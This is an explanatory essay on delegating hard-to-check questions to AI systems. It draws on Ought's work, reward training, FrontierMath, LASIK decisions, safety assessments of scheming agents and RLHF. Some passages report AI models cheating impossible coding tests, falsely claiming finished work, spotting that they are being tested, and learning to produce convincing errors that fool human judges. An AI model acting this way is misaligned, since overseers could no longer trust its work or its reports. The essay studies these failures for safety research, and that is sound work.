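# Delegating open-ended questions to trained AI systems when the answers cannot easily be checked

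## Closed tasks, open-ended questions and the problem of delegating them

People hand questions to those who know more than they do. A patient asks a surgeon, a foundation asks a research group, and many people now ask an AI system. This works well only when the person asking can tell afterwards whether the answer was good, since otherwise they have no sound basis for rewarding a good answer more than a bad one. The problem is an old one among humans, and it is now also a technical one, because developers train AI systems by scoring their outputs, which is a kind of reward.

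Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research group Ought, described the problem in a 2019 talk at the EA Global conference, which he later rewrote as Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*. In his example, a person who wears glasses is considering laser eye surgery (LASIK). A good answer would account for the operation's risks and costs, the person's preferences, and the weight they give to different kinds of reasons. Doctors know part of what matters, former patients know another part, and machine experts may one day know more than either. Stuhlmüller then supposes that none of these experts cares about the person asking and that each tries only to maximize a score. For a human expert, the score could be a fee that depends on how the asker rates the answer. For a machine, it is the number that training increases. If one expert replies that the risk of complications outweighs the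 benefits, and another that the surgery will save more money and time over ten years than it takes, the asker has to reward one of them without knowing which one to choose.

### What makes a task closed

A closed task is one whose success anyone can check directly. We can count territory to see who won a game of Go, check whether a company's revenue went up, or see whether a man called Bob paid for a book we wanted him to buy. Ought pairs each of these tasks with an open-ended one, where working out what counts as a good answer is part of the work. Designing a great board game requires a view of what makes a game great. It should presumably be fun and perhaps also bring people together, but neither is easy to pin down. Increasing the value that a company creates for society means different things for different companies, and it may depend on the views of whoever is asking. Finding a book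 that will help Bob requires knowing what he needs help with and what he would count as help.

Closed tasks and open-ended questions differ in how people recognise success, which is a poor guide to difficulty. Beating a Go champion is very hard but trivial to verify, while almost anyone can manage the open-ended task of recommending Bob a book. Some closed questions are also hard for a layperson to check. The rate of complications at a particular clinic has a right value, but a patient may have no way to verify the figure the clinic quotes. Someone asking whether to get LASIK lacks knowledge of this kind and must also decide how to weigh a small risk of lasting harm against years of convenience. Parts of the LASIK question are still closed, since anyone can read the ten most relevant Reddit posts on it and see which factors they discuss. Ought's proposal, factored evaluation, tries to use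 such parts to evaluate the answer to the whole question.

### How a score trains a model

Given a question, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Drawing words one after another from those probabilities produces an answer, and drawing again usually produces a different one. Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, exploits this variation:

1. The model produces several answers to the same question.
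2. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, gives each answer a number. This number is the reward signal.
3. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that fix its probabilities, so that answers with above-average scores become likelier and the others less likely.
4. The cycle starts again with new questions, and a training run repeats it a great many times.

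Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and let r be the score of that answer. A simple version of the third step moves the parameters in the direction (r − b) ∇ log π(y | x), where b is the average score. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of change that makes answer y more probable. The factor (r − b) sets the size of the step and its sign, so the update makes the answer more probable if r is above b and less probable if it is below. The answer's truth and usefulness affect the update only through r.

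Training uses many scores, so they have to be easy to obtain. They also have to come quickly and often, because a model cannot learn from an answer until it has been scored. If the only measure of a LASIK recommendation is the patient's eyesight in ten years' time, training on it has to wait ten years. The scores must also be accurate. In Ought's experiments, a person picks one of two answers to a question about an article they haven't read. Stuhlmüller suggests imagining that both answers are samples from one language model and that the person's choice supplies the reward. The two replies about LASIK can be treated in the same way. Suppose one sample is right and the other wrong, the chosen one earns +1 and the rejected one −1, and the person picks the right one with probability p. The right answer then earns 2p − 1 on average, which is 1 if the person always chooses correctly and 0.2 if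 they do so 60% of the time. At 60%, it takes about 24 comparisons for that average to be as large as its own standard error. At 51%, it takes about 2,500. At 50% the choices carry no information, and below 50% training makes wrong answers more likely. More data can average out random mistakes, but if the person tends to favour a certain kind of wrong answer, more data only trains the model to produce that kind more reliably.

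### A closed task at its limit: FrontierMath Tier 4

Mathematics problems with one checkable answer suit this kind of training well, and progress on them has been fast. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, maintains FrontierMath, a test of original problems written by expert mathematicians. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its hardest part, Tier 4. Each spent some weeks on a small piece of research and condensed the result into a question that a computer can mark. As Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains, the model submits a short program that returns its answer. The program may run for at most 30 seconds. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns none.

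When FrontierMath's Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) put it at 6.3% that month. By September 2026, the best score had risen to 97.6%, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated because AI systems had by then solved every problem in it at least once.

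The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* covers the original 50 problems. After OpenAI found more errors than it had expected, Epoch AI audited the collection and, in June 2026, corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. In November 2025 it had also given models ten times as much room to work in. But the corrections cannot explain most of the rise. At launch, all models in all runs together had solved three problems. If they had also solved all 12 that later needed correcting, they would have reached 15 out of 43, or 35%. The later score (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*) calls for caution because OpenAI measured it itself, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. OpenAI also attributes the model to work on several stages of training, so the whole gain cannot be credited to reinforcement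 learning.

Even in mathematics, the score measures less than a mathematician would want. The three early solutions counted as solved although they relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. The June update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, even though careful reviewers can usually settle who is right in mathematics. Closed tasks can also stay hard. Epoch AI's newest set consists of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, for which a model must supply a proof that a computer can verify line by line, and 量子位 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two. Test designers are running short of material that is both easy to mark and hard to solve. According to a May 2026 newsletter summarized in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, new tests must give up at least one of four conveniences, one of which is being "easy to grade".

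### The problem as one of mechanism design

Stuhlmüller's recipe for any task is to find experts who could solve it in principle, then give them robust incentives to solve it for you. He left the first step largely to others and worked on the second. In 2019 Ought had to use human participants as its experts, because no machine learning system could answer complex questions in ordinary language. Current systems can, so giving them robust incentives is now a practical problem too.

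Economists call this kind of work mechanism design. It starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that will lead self-interested people to bring it about. Here the asker has a question and sets the rules, which together make up the mechanism. The experts know the rules, and they know more about the subject than the asker does. They choose what to answer and, where the rules allow, which arguments to add. A judge, often the asker, reads their submissions, may question them further, and reaches a verdict, which the rules turn into a score for each expert. The judge may know the asker's preferences well, but lacks the ground truth (the correct answer, known independently of the experts and the judge) and cannot retrace all of the experts' reasoning. The quality of an answer therefore affects an expert's score only as far as it affects the verdict.

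A solution must make untrusted experts as helpful as experts who want to help. Let K be everything an expert knows, a*(K) the answer that a well-meaning expert with the same knowledge would give, and S(a) the score that answer a earns. An expert who wants only a high score will choose the answer with the highest expected S(a), given K. The mechanism works if that answer is a*(K). Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible when an expert scores highest by answering honestly. Matching a well-meaning expert requires a little more, because such an expert would also gather information before answering, and the rules must make that effort worthwhile.

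Simple rules fail if, for example, LASIK would be a mistake for this person but the judge finds "yes" and "no" equally convincing. Both answers then have the same expected score, so the expert has no reason to prefer the true one. If "yes" is easier to argue convincingly, the expert has a reason to prefer the false one. Raising the fee would multiply both scores by the same factor and leave the expert's preference unchanged, so the asker has to change what the verdict depends on.

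### What the framing assumes and what it leaves out

Saying that a model "cares" only about its score is shorthand for the effect of training, which favours whatever scored well. As a first approximation, the trained model behaves like a person trying to score well. This assumption lets one analysis cover both humans and machines. Human experts differ widely in knowledge and motivation, want things besides money, and may need carefully built interfaces, while machine experts raise questions about architecture and training data. Stuhlmüller sets all of this aside to study what the two cases share, reasoning that a mechanism with few assumptions about its experts will work for more of them. Little is lost if an expert turns out to be honest anyway.

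The assumption is less pessimistic than it looks, though. An expert who cares only about the score doesn't care whether the person has the operation. An expert with its own agenda might accept a lower score to influence that decision, and a mechanism that works on pure score-seekers offers no protection against that. With machines, this possibility is part of what researchers call inner alignment, the question of whether the goals a model acquires in training match the score used to train it. A model could acquire a goal that produces high scores during training but leads it to act differently afterwards. Incentive compatibility concerns what a score-seeker would do, so it doesn't establish that training produces one. Stuhlmüller accepts this and expects that designers will eventually have to assume more about their experts than a wish for a high score, but he defends the simpler assumption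 as a place to start.

### The same problem without machines

Delegating open-ended questions would be a problem even without AI. Stuhlmüller's example is a donor who funds cancer research and wants the researchers to rule out dead ends quickly. The researchers want that too, but they also want publications and a career, and abandoning a dead end quickly may not help much with either. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who donated to Ought and sat on its board, similarly observed that it is easier to hire someone to run a conference that participants will rate highly than one that helps them work out how to achieve their goals, because the ratings arrive immediately. He was more confident that this problem is real than that the AI safety field understood alignment correctly, but he would not have ranked it as his top priority without the connection to AI. He also expected progress on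 it to shift the use of AI towards helping people with long-term challenges, relative to inventing new technologies or manipulating people.

A reader asked Christiano whether economists had already solved this problem. He replied that their work on principals and agents (askers and experts, in the terms used here) mostly assumes that the principal can eventually discover the truth or see how a decision turned out, at least in part or with some effort or expense. He knew only of negative results for cases without such ground truth. That was too sweeping, since the literature on peer prediction studies how to pay experts by comparing their reports with one another. He made a stronger point about institutions, which he thought nearly always rely on trusted experts or a principal who understands the field, on a trusted person who can follow the experts' reasoning once they explain it, or on watching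 outcomes to see what works. He could not think of an institution that does well without any of these three supports, and he expected all three to fail quickly once the experts are powerful AI systems.

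## Why some answers cannot be checked: a medical decision and an AI risk assessment

According to Ought, open-ended questions are hard to delegate because the two obvious ways to check an answer, watching outcomes and following the expert's reasoning, both fail. Outcomes may take years to appear and may be uninformative even then. The asker cannot follow the reasoning because they lack the expert's knowledge, which is why they asked. A third obstacle is that the right answer may depend on the asker's values, so an expert can have every fact right and still give bad advice. A fourth is that a wrong answer may do harm that leaves no second try, so the asker cannot learn from the mistake in the usual way. These obstacles can occur separately, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Deciding whether to have LASIK involves all four, though people have found partial ways around each. Most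 of those workarounds are missing when the question is whether an AI system is safe to deploy.

### LASIK: outcomes that come late and prove little

LASIK, in which a surgeon uses a laser to reshape the cornea, the clear dome at the front of the eye, is one of the most common elective procedures in the world. *Laser-Assisted In Situ Keratomileusis (LASIK) Lasers* (2022), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on what manufacturers should tell patients, describes a project on patients' quality of life that the agency and two partners began in October 2009. According to the guidance, valid data were scarce at the time on some outcomes that only patients can report, such as how they feel and function. The last of the resulting studies ended in 2014, and the draft guidance followed in July 2022. Someone who had the operation in 2009 had to choose without those data, and anyone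 scoring the advice they got would have lacked them too.

The outcomes are also noisy. *Comparison of Zeiss MEL90 and Alcon WaveLight EX500 Excimer Lasers* describes a trial of one laser on short-sighted people, in which 71 of 174 patients reported seeing halos around lights before surgery. Six months afterwards, 52 of those 71 (73.2%) said the halos had gone, while 14 of the other 103 (13.6%) said they now had them. If an adviser had told all 174 to go ahead, for the same reasons, the advice would look good to the 52 whose halos went away and bad to the 14 who gained them.

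Even when the result is clear, patients see only the outcome of the option they chose. Someone who has eye surgery never learns how the next ten years would have gone with glasses. Clinical trials get around this by comparing groups, but detecting a rare harm takes many patients. If one clinic causes lasting harm in 1% of operations and another in 2%, telling them apart takes about 2,300 patients at each clinic by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). One patient's good result is therefore almost no evidence that the advice to choose that clinic was good, which limits any scheme that pays experts based on later outcomes.

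### Reasoning that a patient cannot follow

When outcomes cannot show which answer is right, the asker has to judge the argument. The FDA wrote its draft because it was concerned that some patients do not receive, or do not understand, information about the risks and benefits of LASIK. It recommends that manufacturers test their leaflets on representative readers, for instance by asking them to explain what they have learned, and revise the text until readers understand it. This can work for a leaflet because the regulator has specialists who can check whether the content is true. A patient comparing two experts' answers has to understand them and also judge whether they are true.

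Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how well laypeople judge medical answers. They took 150 questions from an online platform where doctors answer patients and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians' combined ratings put 56% of the model's answers in a high-accuracy group and the rest in a low-accuracy group. Laypeople who did not know the source of an answer rated the low-accuracy ones about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' replies. They also said they would probably follow the advice, some of which could have harmed them. In a separate experiment, 98 participants guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer. They were right about half the time and about as confident when wrong as when right. They also felt they understood the low-accuracy answers better than the doctors'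 (4.56 against 4.32 on a five-point scale).

In one exchange in the material, a patient asks whether lung reduction surgery will fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor answers with a flat no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube, and the surgery is an elective procedure for something else. The model's answer is that the surgery may help but is not guaranteed to. To someone without medical training, the model's answer can easily look more careful.

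The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because their forum replies were short and sometimes clumsy. The low-accuracy group also included answers that the physicians only doubted. The ratings still had some value, since the high-accuracy answers scored above the doctors'. But if laypeople's ratings were the reward signal, a doubtful answer would receive about the same reward as a doctor's.

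Ratings may matter less than what people do with the advice. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run in March 2024 with 600 laypeople in Germany. Each read a real patient's description of symptoms and decided whether it called for emergency care, a doctor's appointment or treatment at home. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and decided again. The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but was almost unchanged with ChatGPT, at 54.8% before and 54.2% after.

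A model's accuracy when it decides alone is a poor guide to the accuracy of the people it advises. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a systematic review, gives a range of 58% to 76% for language models deciding such cases alone and 47% to 62% for laypeople. The people who read ChatGPT's advice thus stayed within the range for people with no advice. Ada alone solved 19 of the 27 cases, or 70%, and its readers came much closer to that. After reading ChatGPT's advice, 83% kept their first decision. Those who changed it mostly chose more urgent care, and the share of self-care cases that participants recognised fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. In separate interviews, some users said that ChatGPT had not explained how it reached its recommendation, and some who got advice that contradicted their first impression decided to see a doctor soon.

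Participants in the trial saw a fixed page and could not ask follow-up questions, so a real conversation might have gone better or worse. The models have changed since the trial, though perhaps less on this task than one would expect. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases. The best model reached 74% accuracy, and newer models did no better overall. Advice on where to seek care is also much easier to check than advice on whether to have LASIK, because physicians can agree on the right answer to each case.

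### What the patient values

Doctors call some choices preference-sensitive. *Shared decision making when patients consider surgery for lumbar herniated disc* applies the term to back surgery because the evidence does not clearly favour surgery over no surgery, or the reverse. *The Meaning of Screening*, an article on prenatal testing, describes preference-based decisions as ones with no "correct" medical option. These criteria differ because further trials could show which treatment for a herniated disc leaves patients in less pain, but they cannot show how much a particular person should mind seeing halos at night.

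Patients' values can reverse the answer even when the facts are the same, as figures from the laser trial show. Short-sighted patients who saw no halos before surgery had a 13.6% chance of developing them. If the benefit of doing without glasses is 1 and the harm of permanent halos is h, then, ignoring everything else, surgery is worthwhile when 0.136 × h is less than 1. This means halos must be less than about seven times as bad as needing glasses. A keen swimmer who rarely drives after dark might put h at 2, while someone who drives a lorry at night might put it at 20, so surgery is worthwhile for the swimmer but not for the driver. For long-sighted patients in the same trial, the chance of new halos was 24.6%, which lowers the threshold to about four.

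The same difficulty arises in wording the risk. According to the FDA's draft, roughly 41% of patients may notice glare, halos, double vision or similar disturbances. The National Center for Health Research's *Comment on Proposed Labeling Recommendations for Patients Considering LASIK* asked the agency to add that these disturbances can make driving very difficult, especially at night, and that glasses or contact lenses are unlikely to correct them. The addition would not change the 41% figure, but it would help readers work out their own h.

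Medicine's tool for this is the decision aid, a leaflet, video or website that sets out the options and helps patients work out what matters to them. Cochrane's *Decision aids help people who are facing health treatment or screening decisions* draws on 209 studies covering 107,698 adults and 71 decisions. According to the summary of that evidence in *The Meaning of Screening*, decision aids raised patients' knowledge by 12 points on a 100-point scale and nearly doubled the chance that they judged the risks accurately, with no sign of added anxiety or regret. Bringing choices into line with values is harder. *Clarifying Values*, a meta-analysis of trials, found that exercises asking patients explicitly what matters to them reduced the share of choices that conflicted with their values by 4 percentage points. *Development of a web-based patient decision aid for myopia laser correction method*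 (Delshad Aghdam, Zarei and Mohammadi, 2024) describes a decision aid for short-sighted people considering laser surgery, but the project stopped at early testing and did not measure whether people chose better with it.

This obstacle partly helps someone designing rewards, because the asker knows something the expert doesn't. If an expert never asks about night driving, even a layperson can notice the omission. But the asker's knowledge is limited, since few people can say in advance how they would feel about living with halos. The expert also has to learn what the asker knows. In a survey of 40 patients at the spine clinic in the back surgery study, between a third and two thirds reported that they had not been fully engaged in a shared decision. And an expert who knows what the asker hopes to hear can earn a good rating by saying it.

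### A patient cannot repeat the operation, but medicine can

A surgeon cannot put back the corneal tissue that the laser removes, so a mistaken yes to surgery may be permanent. After a mistaken no, the person wears glasses for some years but can still change their mind. This difference is a reason to demand better evidence for a yes.

Medicine as a whole, however, can learn from a great many operations. A patient with a bad result gets no second try, but the record of what happened helps the next patient, and each mistake harms only one person. Surgeons could go on performing LASIK while the FDA held a public meeting about it in 2008, collected patients' reports for years and then proposed new warnings. Learning from many separate cases is the main reason medical advice improves, although individual patients can hardly check it.

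### "Is this AI system safe to deploy?"

Developers face this question each time they consider releasing a new system. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines a demanding form of it, in which a developer uses AI agents for a growing share of its alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Each generation of agents helps to examine the next. The research ends in what the paper calls an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The paper assumes that the agents doing the research are not scheming either, but argues that the assessment could still be convincing and catastrophically wrong.

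The outcome is harder to observe in an AI risk assessment than with LASIK. The developer wants to know whether the system will take harmful actions once it is in use, but cannot safely find out by deploying a potentially dangerous system where it could do serious harm. Researchers therefore study the system's behaviour in test situations, signals from inside the network, attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour, and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about the system in real use. A first year without incidents after release would be only weak evidence of safety, because a system that misbehaves only in rare circumstances can look safe until those circumstances arise. A developer that doesn't release a system never learns what it would have done, just as a patient who keeps wearing glasses never learns how the surgery would have turned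 out.

Of the obstacles, the lack of a second try differs most between the two cases. Bowkis and colleagues point out that scientists' judgement has often been poor and that science progressed anyway. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. That mistake was tolerable because it hurt nobody. Errors are corrected less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. An overoptimistic AI safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error, and the error would then harm more people than a wrong medical decision about one patient.

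How serious this is depends on what the system can do. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models frequently write out their intentions in their reasoning or deceive in obvious ways. A developer can also withdraw a model that misbehaves. The argument applies most strongly to systems more capable than people, on which nobody can yet test safety methods. A method that works on weaker models may fail on stronger ones, which makes every result it produces less certain.

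### Clear criteria and reliable judges

Bowkis and colleagues follow the alignment researcher Jan Leike in placing research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Their examples are proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task, such as drawing conclusions from a research paper or identifying the objects in a picture, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about how well someone has done it.

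They separate a task's fuzziness from how hard it is to supervise, which depends on how good people's judgement is. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet almost everyone can tell whether there is a bus in it. Identifying the bus is therefore fuzzy but easy to supervise, and developers can easily train a model on people's verdicts. They place ordinary writing in the same group, so the fluent prose of current models shows that training works on fuzzy tasks that people judge reliably, but is weak evidence about tasks that people don't judge reliably.

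Clear criteria don't guarantee easy checking. A proof is either valid or not, but a reader may still accept a bad one, and the paper lists compelling but false mathematical proofs among the errors of current models. It focuses mainly on tasks that are both fuzzy and hard to supervise, where there are no clear criteria and human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, researchers might train a small model to deceive and then find a method that detects the deception. Experts disagree on questions such as how much this result reveals about a much larger model that nobody trained to deceive, and they may also share a bias that averaging their answers doesn't remove.

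A task can also be easy for some people to supervise and hard for others, as with medical advice. Four physicians established which answers were accurate, which allowed Shekar and colleagues to show that laypeople misjudged them. Bowkis and colleagues recommend such tasks for experiments in which a non-expert tries to judge the answers with some form of help and an expert supplies the ground truth. But no expert can supply the ground truth on whether a system more capable than any person is safe.

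### Why errors made by AI may be harder to spot

Human researchers also make mistakes that their peers miss, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from research done by AI. The most general is that training selects for approval. Suppose a batch of research contains ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and reviewers catch nine of the obvious ones but only one of the subtle ones. One obvious error and nine subtle ones remain. If the reviewers' verdicts serve as the reward signal, training reduces the kinds of errors they catch but not the kinds they miss. Human researchers also want to please reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the pressure on a model to be stronger, because its training pushes all of its output towards approval.

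AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. In one example, an agent builds a test for scheming and stores it in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the file name, it can tell that it is being tested. Any reviewer could fix this in seconds but might never check for it. Subtler clues could also reveal the test, since models can recognise who wrote a text from small details in it.

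Checking is also difficult because agents can produce research faster than people can read it, which leads to hurried reviews. Agents may also come to design the measures used to judge later work, and a hidden flaw in such a measure would affect everything that other agents optimise against it. In the longer run, the best argument that a system is safe may use concepts that people cannot follow at all, whereas a patient who cannot follow a surgeon's argument can at least ask another surgeon.

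These are mostly reasons to expect hidden errors. Direct evidence is hard to get because errors have to be found before anyone can count them. Some comes from developers' own figures from April 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished the job. These figures show that current models produce misleading work when honest work would fail. But the testers knew beforehand that the tasks were impossible, so the figures don't measure how often similar work gets past reviewers who lack that kind of knowledge.

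### Ten passed tests and one shared assumption

An assessment can be wrong even when every result in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each present evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. Treating them as ten independent pieces of evidence makes scheming look very unlikely, but if the theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten may fail.

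A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that before any testing a system is as likely to be unsafe as safe. Safe systems always pass each test, and unsafe ones pass it 30% of the time. Let q be the probability that an unsafe system passes every test. Since the two possibilities started out equally likely and a safe system is certain to pass, Bayes' rule gives

P(unsafe | all passed) = q / (1 + q).

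If the ten tests are independent, q is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006, and the probability that the system is unsafe is about 6 in a million. Now suppose that all ten tests share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, for example that the system cannot tell a test from real use. If the assumption is false, every system passes every test. Then q = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰, or just over 0.1, and the probability that the system is unsafe is about 9%.

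| Tests passed | Probability unsafe, independent tests | Probability unsafe, shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 23% | 27% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 15% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 9.1% |

The two columns are close after one test but differ by a factor of about 15,000 after ten. With the shared assumption, nearly all of the benefit comes from the first three tests, and no number of further tests would bring the risk below 9%. Ten passes also raise the probability that the assumption is false from 10% to 18%, because the system is certain to pass every test if the assumption is false, but not if it is true. In that 18% of cases, the system is still as likely to be unsafe as it was at the start, which was 50%, and half of 18% gives the 9% in the table.

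More varied tests would lower the risk in this example. If five tests rely on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption has an independent 10% chance of being false, passing all ten leaves a risk of about 1%. Reducing the doubt about the single shared assumption from 10% to 1% would have about the same effect.

The calculation is this simple only when the assessor knows which assumption the tests share and how doubtful it is. Bowkis and colleagues expect many such links between results to remain unknown. Agents with the same weights and training data may repeat each other's mistakes, reviewers share biases, and researchers across whole fields rely on the same methods. Results can depend on each other as a group even when every pair looks independent. These links can also change suddenly. If a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had set this possibility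 aside would fail at once.

Engineers who write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe, sometimes draw such dependencies as a network of probabilities, which may help here. An agent could also pick out a few key papers so that people have fewer dependencies to consider, but they would then have to trust its choice. Splitting a hard question into easier ones leads to the same problem when the answers are combined, and there seems to be no method that handles correlated probabilities satisfactorily. If agents are instead trained on easier questions in the hope that the skill carries over, someone still has to find out whether it did.

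As with LASIK, the decision to release the system depends on the asker's values as well as the probability that it is unsafe. Suppose releasing a safe system brings a benefit of 1 and releasing an unsafe one causes a loss of L. At a risk of 9%, the odds are about ten to one in favour of safety, so release is worthwhile only if L is below about 10. At 6 in a million, it is worthwhile for any L up to about 170,000. A developer that overlooks the shared assumption could accept a risk that it would have refused on its own values. A LASIK patient would experience any halos personally, but much of the loss from an unsafe AI system could fall on people who had no say in its release.

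### How developers reach a verdict today

For now, people put these assessments together. Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage of automation in which agents run experiments, build test environments and monitor other models for misbehaviour, while people set the goals and decide what the results mean. The assessment may be a formal safety case, a risk report, a collection of experiments or one person's judgement. A typical one might combine many tests in which the model behaved well with some evidence from inside the network. Someone then has to decide whether the tests cover enough situations, whether the model has merely become good at the tests, and whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient. These are all fuzzy tasks, and there is no formula for combining the answers.

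A developer may base part of its assessment on the opinions of its own staff. Bowkis and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 report on testing the model, which includes a survey of employees about their use of it. This is a reasonable source, since people who work with a model every day notice things that tests miss. But their opinions are not independent, because they use the same model, read the same results and talk to one another. If the errors of n people have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. At a correlation of 0.5, 20 employees are equivalent to about 1.9 independent people, and 1,000 employees to just under two.

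## What training does with a substitute score

People who cannot tell whether an answer is good can still score something else about it, such as how convincing it sounds or how many expected points it covers. Training then raises this substitute score, but it improves the answers only to the extent that higher-scoring answers are also better.

### Paying for only part of the work

Economists met this problem in a dispute over teachers' pay. Supporters of bonuses for good test results argued that teachers would work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they thought bonuses would lead teachers to neglect whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model in which the opponents can be right. The usual models of the time gave the agent one task, so pay could affect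 only how much effort the agent made. When a job has several parts, pay also affects how the agent divides their attention among them.

Suppose an expert has one unit of effort to divide between accuracy, a, and polish, p, so that a + p = 1. The asker values the two equally, but a unit of accuracy adds only 0.2 to the score while a unit of polish adds 1:

S = 0.2a + p.

If the expert moves a tenth of the effort from accuracy to polish, the score loses 0.02 points for accuracy and gains 0.1 for polish. This is true however the expert divides the effort at first, so the expert puts all of it into polish and scores 1. An even split would score 0.6.

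Whether this hurts the asker depends on how accuracy and polish combine. An answer is useless if it has no accuracy or if nobody can read it, so 4ap describes its value better than a + p. With 4ap, an even split of effort produces an answer worth 1, while the expert who maximizes the score produces one worth 0, because it lacks one of the two qualities. With a + p, the answer would be worth 1 however the expert divided the effort.

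Removing the bonus might change the expert's choice, although a bigger bonus per point would not. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy a certain amount of work and so do some without a bonus. Suppose that on a fixed fee the expert puts in only half a unit of effort. The fee doesn't depend on how the effort is split, so the expert is willing to divide it evenly, as the asker requests. Then a and p are both 0.25, and the answer is worth 0.25, which is more than it was worth with the bonus, even though the expert put in half the effort.

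Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can measure punctuality but not attention to detail or helpful advice, and a contractor with a bonus for punctuality would neglect the rest. Commercial building contracts do include such clauses, because the clients can specify and monitor quality. The argument holds only if the unmeasured work is essential and the contractor would do some work without a bonus.

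For a language model, the closest equivalent to a weaker incentive is training on the score for fewer steps. A model that has learned from human writing can already answer questions before any reward training, much as a salaried worker does some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, so that a bonus for the first job doesn't draw effort away from the second. Accuracy and polish are hard to separate this way because they are qualities of the same paragraph.

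### How selection concentrates errors

Training can produce the same result without anyone deciding where to put their effort. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the judge passes all 60 along with 4 (10%) of the 40 wrong ones. About 6% of the 64 passing answers are then wrong, so an asker who reads only those is much better off than one who reads all 100. However, the judge cannot detect the four remaining errors, so having it check the answers again would not remove them.

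Training goes further than filtering because it changes what the model produces next. If the model sometimes finds the right answer to a question, training can make that answer more common. Suppose 30% of its answers to a question are right, 10% are convincingly wrong and 60% are obviously wrong. If training removed only the obviously wrong answers, 75% of the model's answers would be right and 25% would be convincingly wrong.

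The outcome is worse on questions that the model cannot answer correctly at all. Suppose all 40 wrong answers are to such questions. Only convincing errors earn a reward on these questions, and they make up one in ten of the answers at the start. If each round of training doubles the odds that an answer passes, those odds rise from 1:9 to 128:9 after seven rounds, and 93% of the model's answers to these questions are then convincing errors. The judge passes about 97 of every 100 answers overall, up from 64, although only 60 are right. Errors rise from 6% to 38% of the answers that pass.

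The judge has applied the same standard throughout training. A test before training would have shown that it caught 90% of wrong answers, but that figure described the untrained model's errors. Evaluators therefore have to measure a judge's reliability again as training proceeds, using the model's current answers.

### Training on human approval

The best-known substitute score for language models is human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of answers, and developers train a second model to predict the ratings, then use its predictions to reward the main model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this training makes models more convincing without making them more correct. It uses tasks with known answers to compare human approval with correctness.

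In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version on predicted ratings of such arguments and another on predicted preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. In the programming task, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest of the available tests. These tests stood in for human checking because a pilot study had found that people mostly tried a couple of simple tests of their own.

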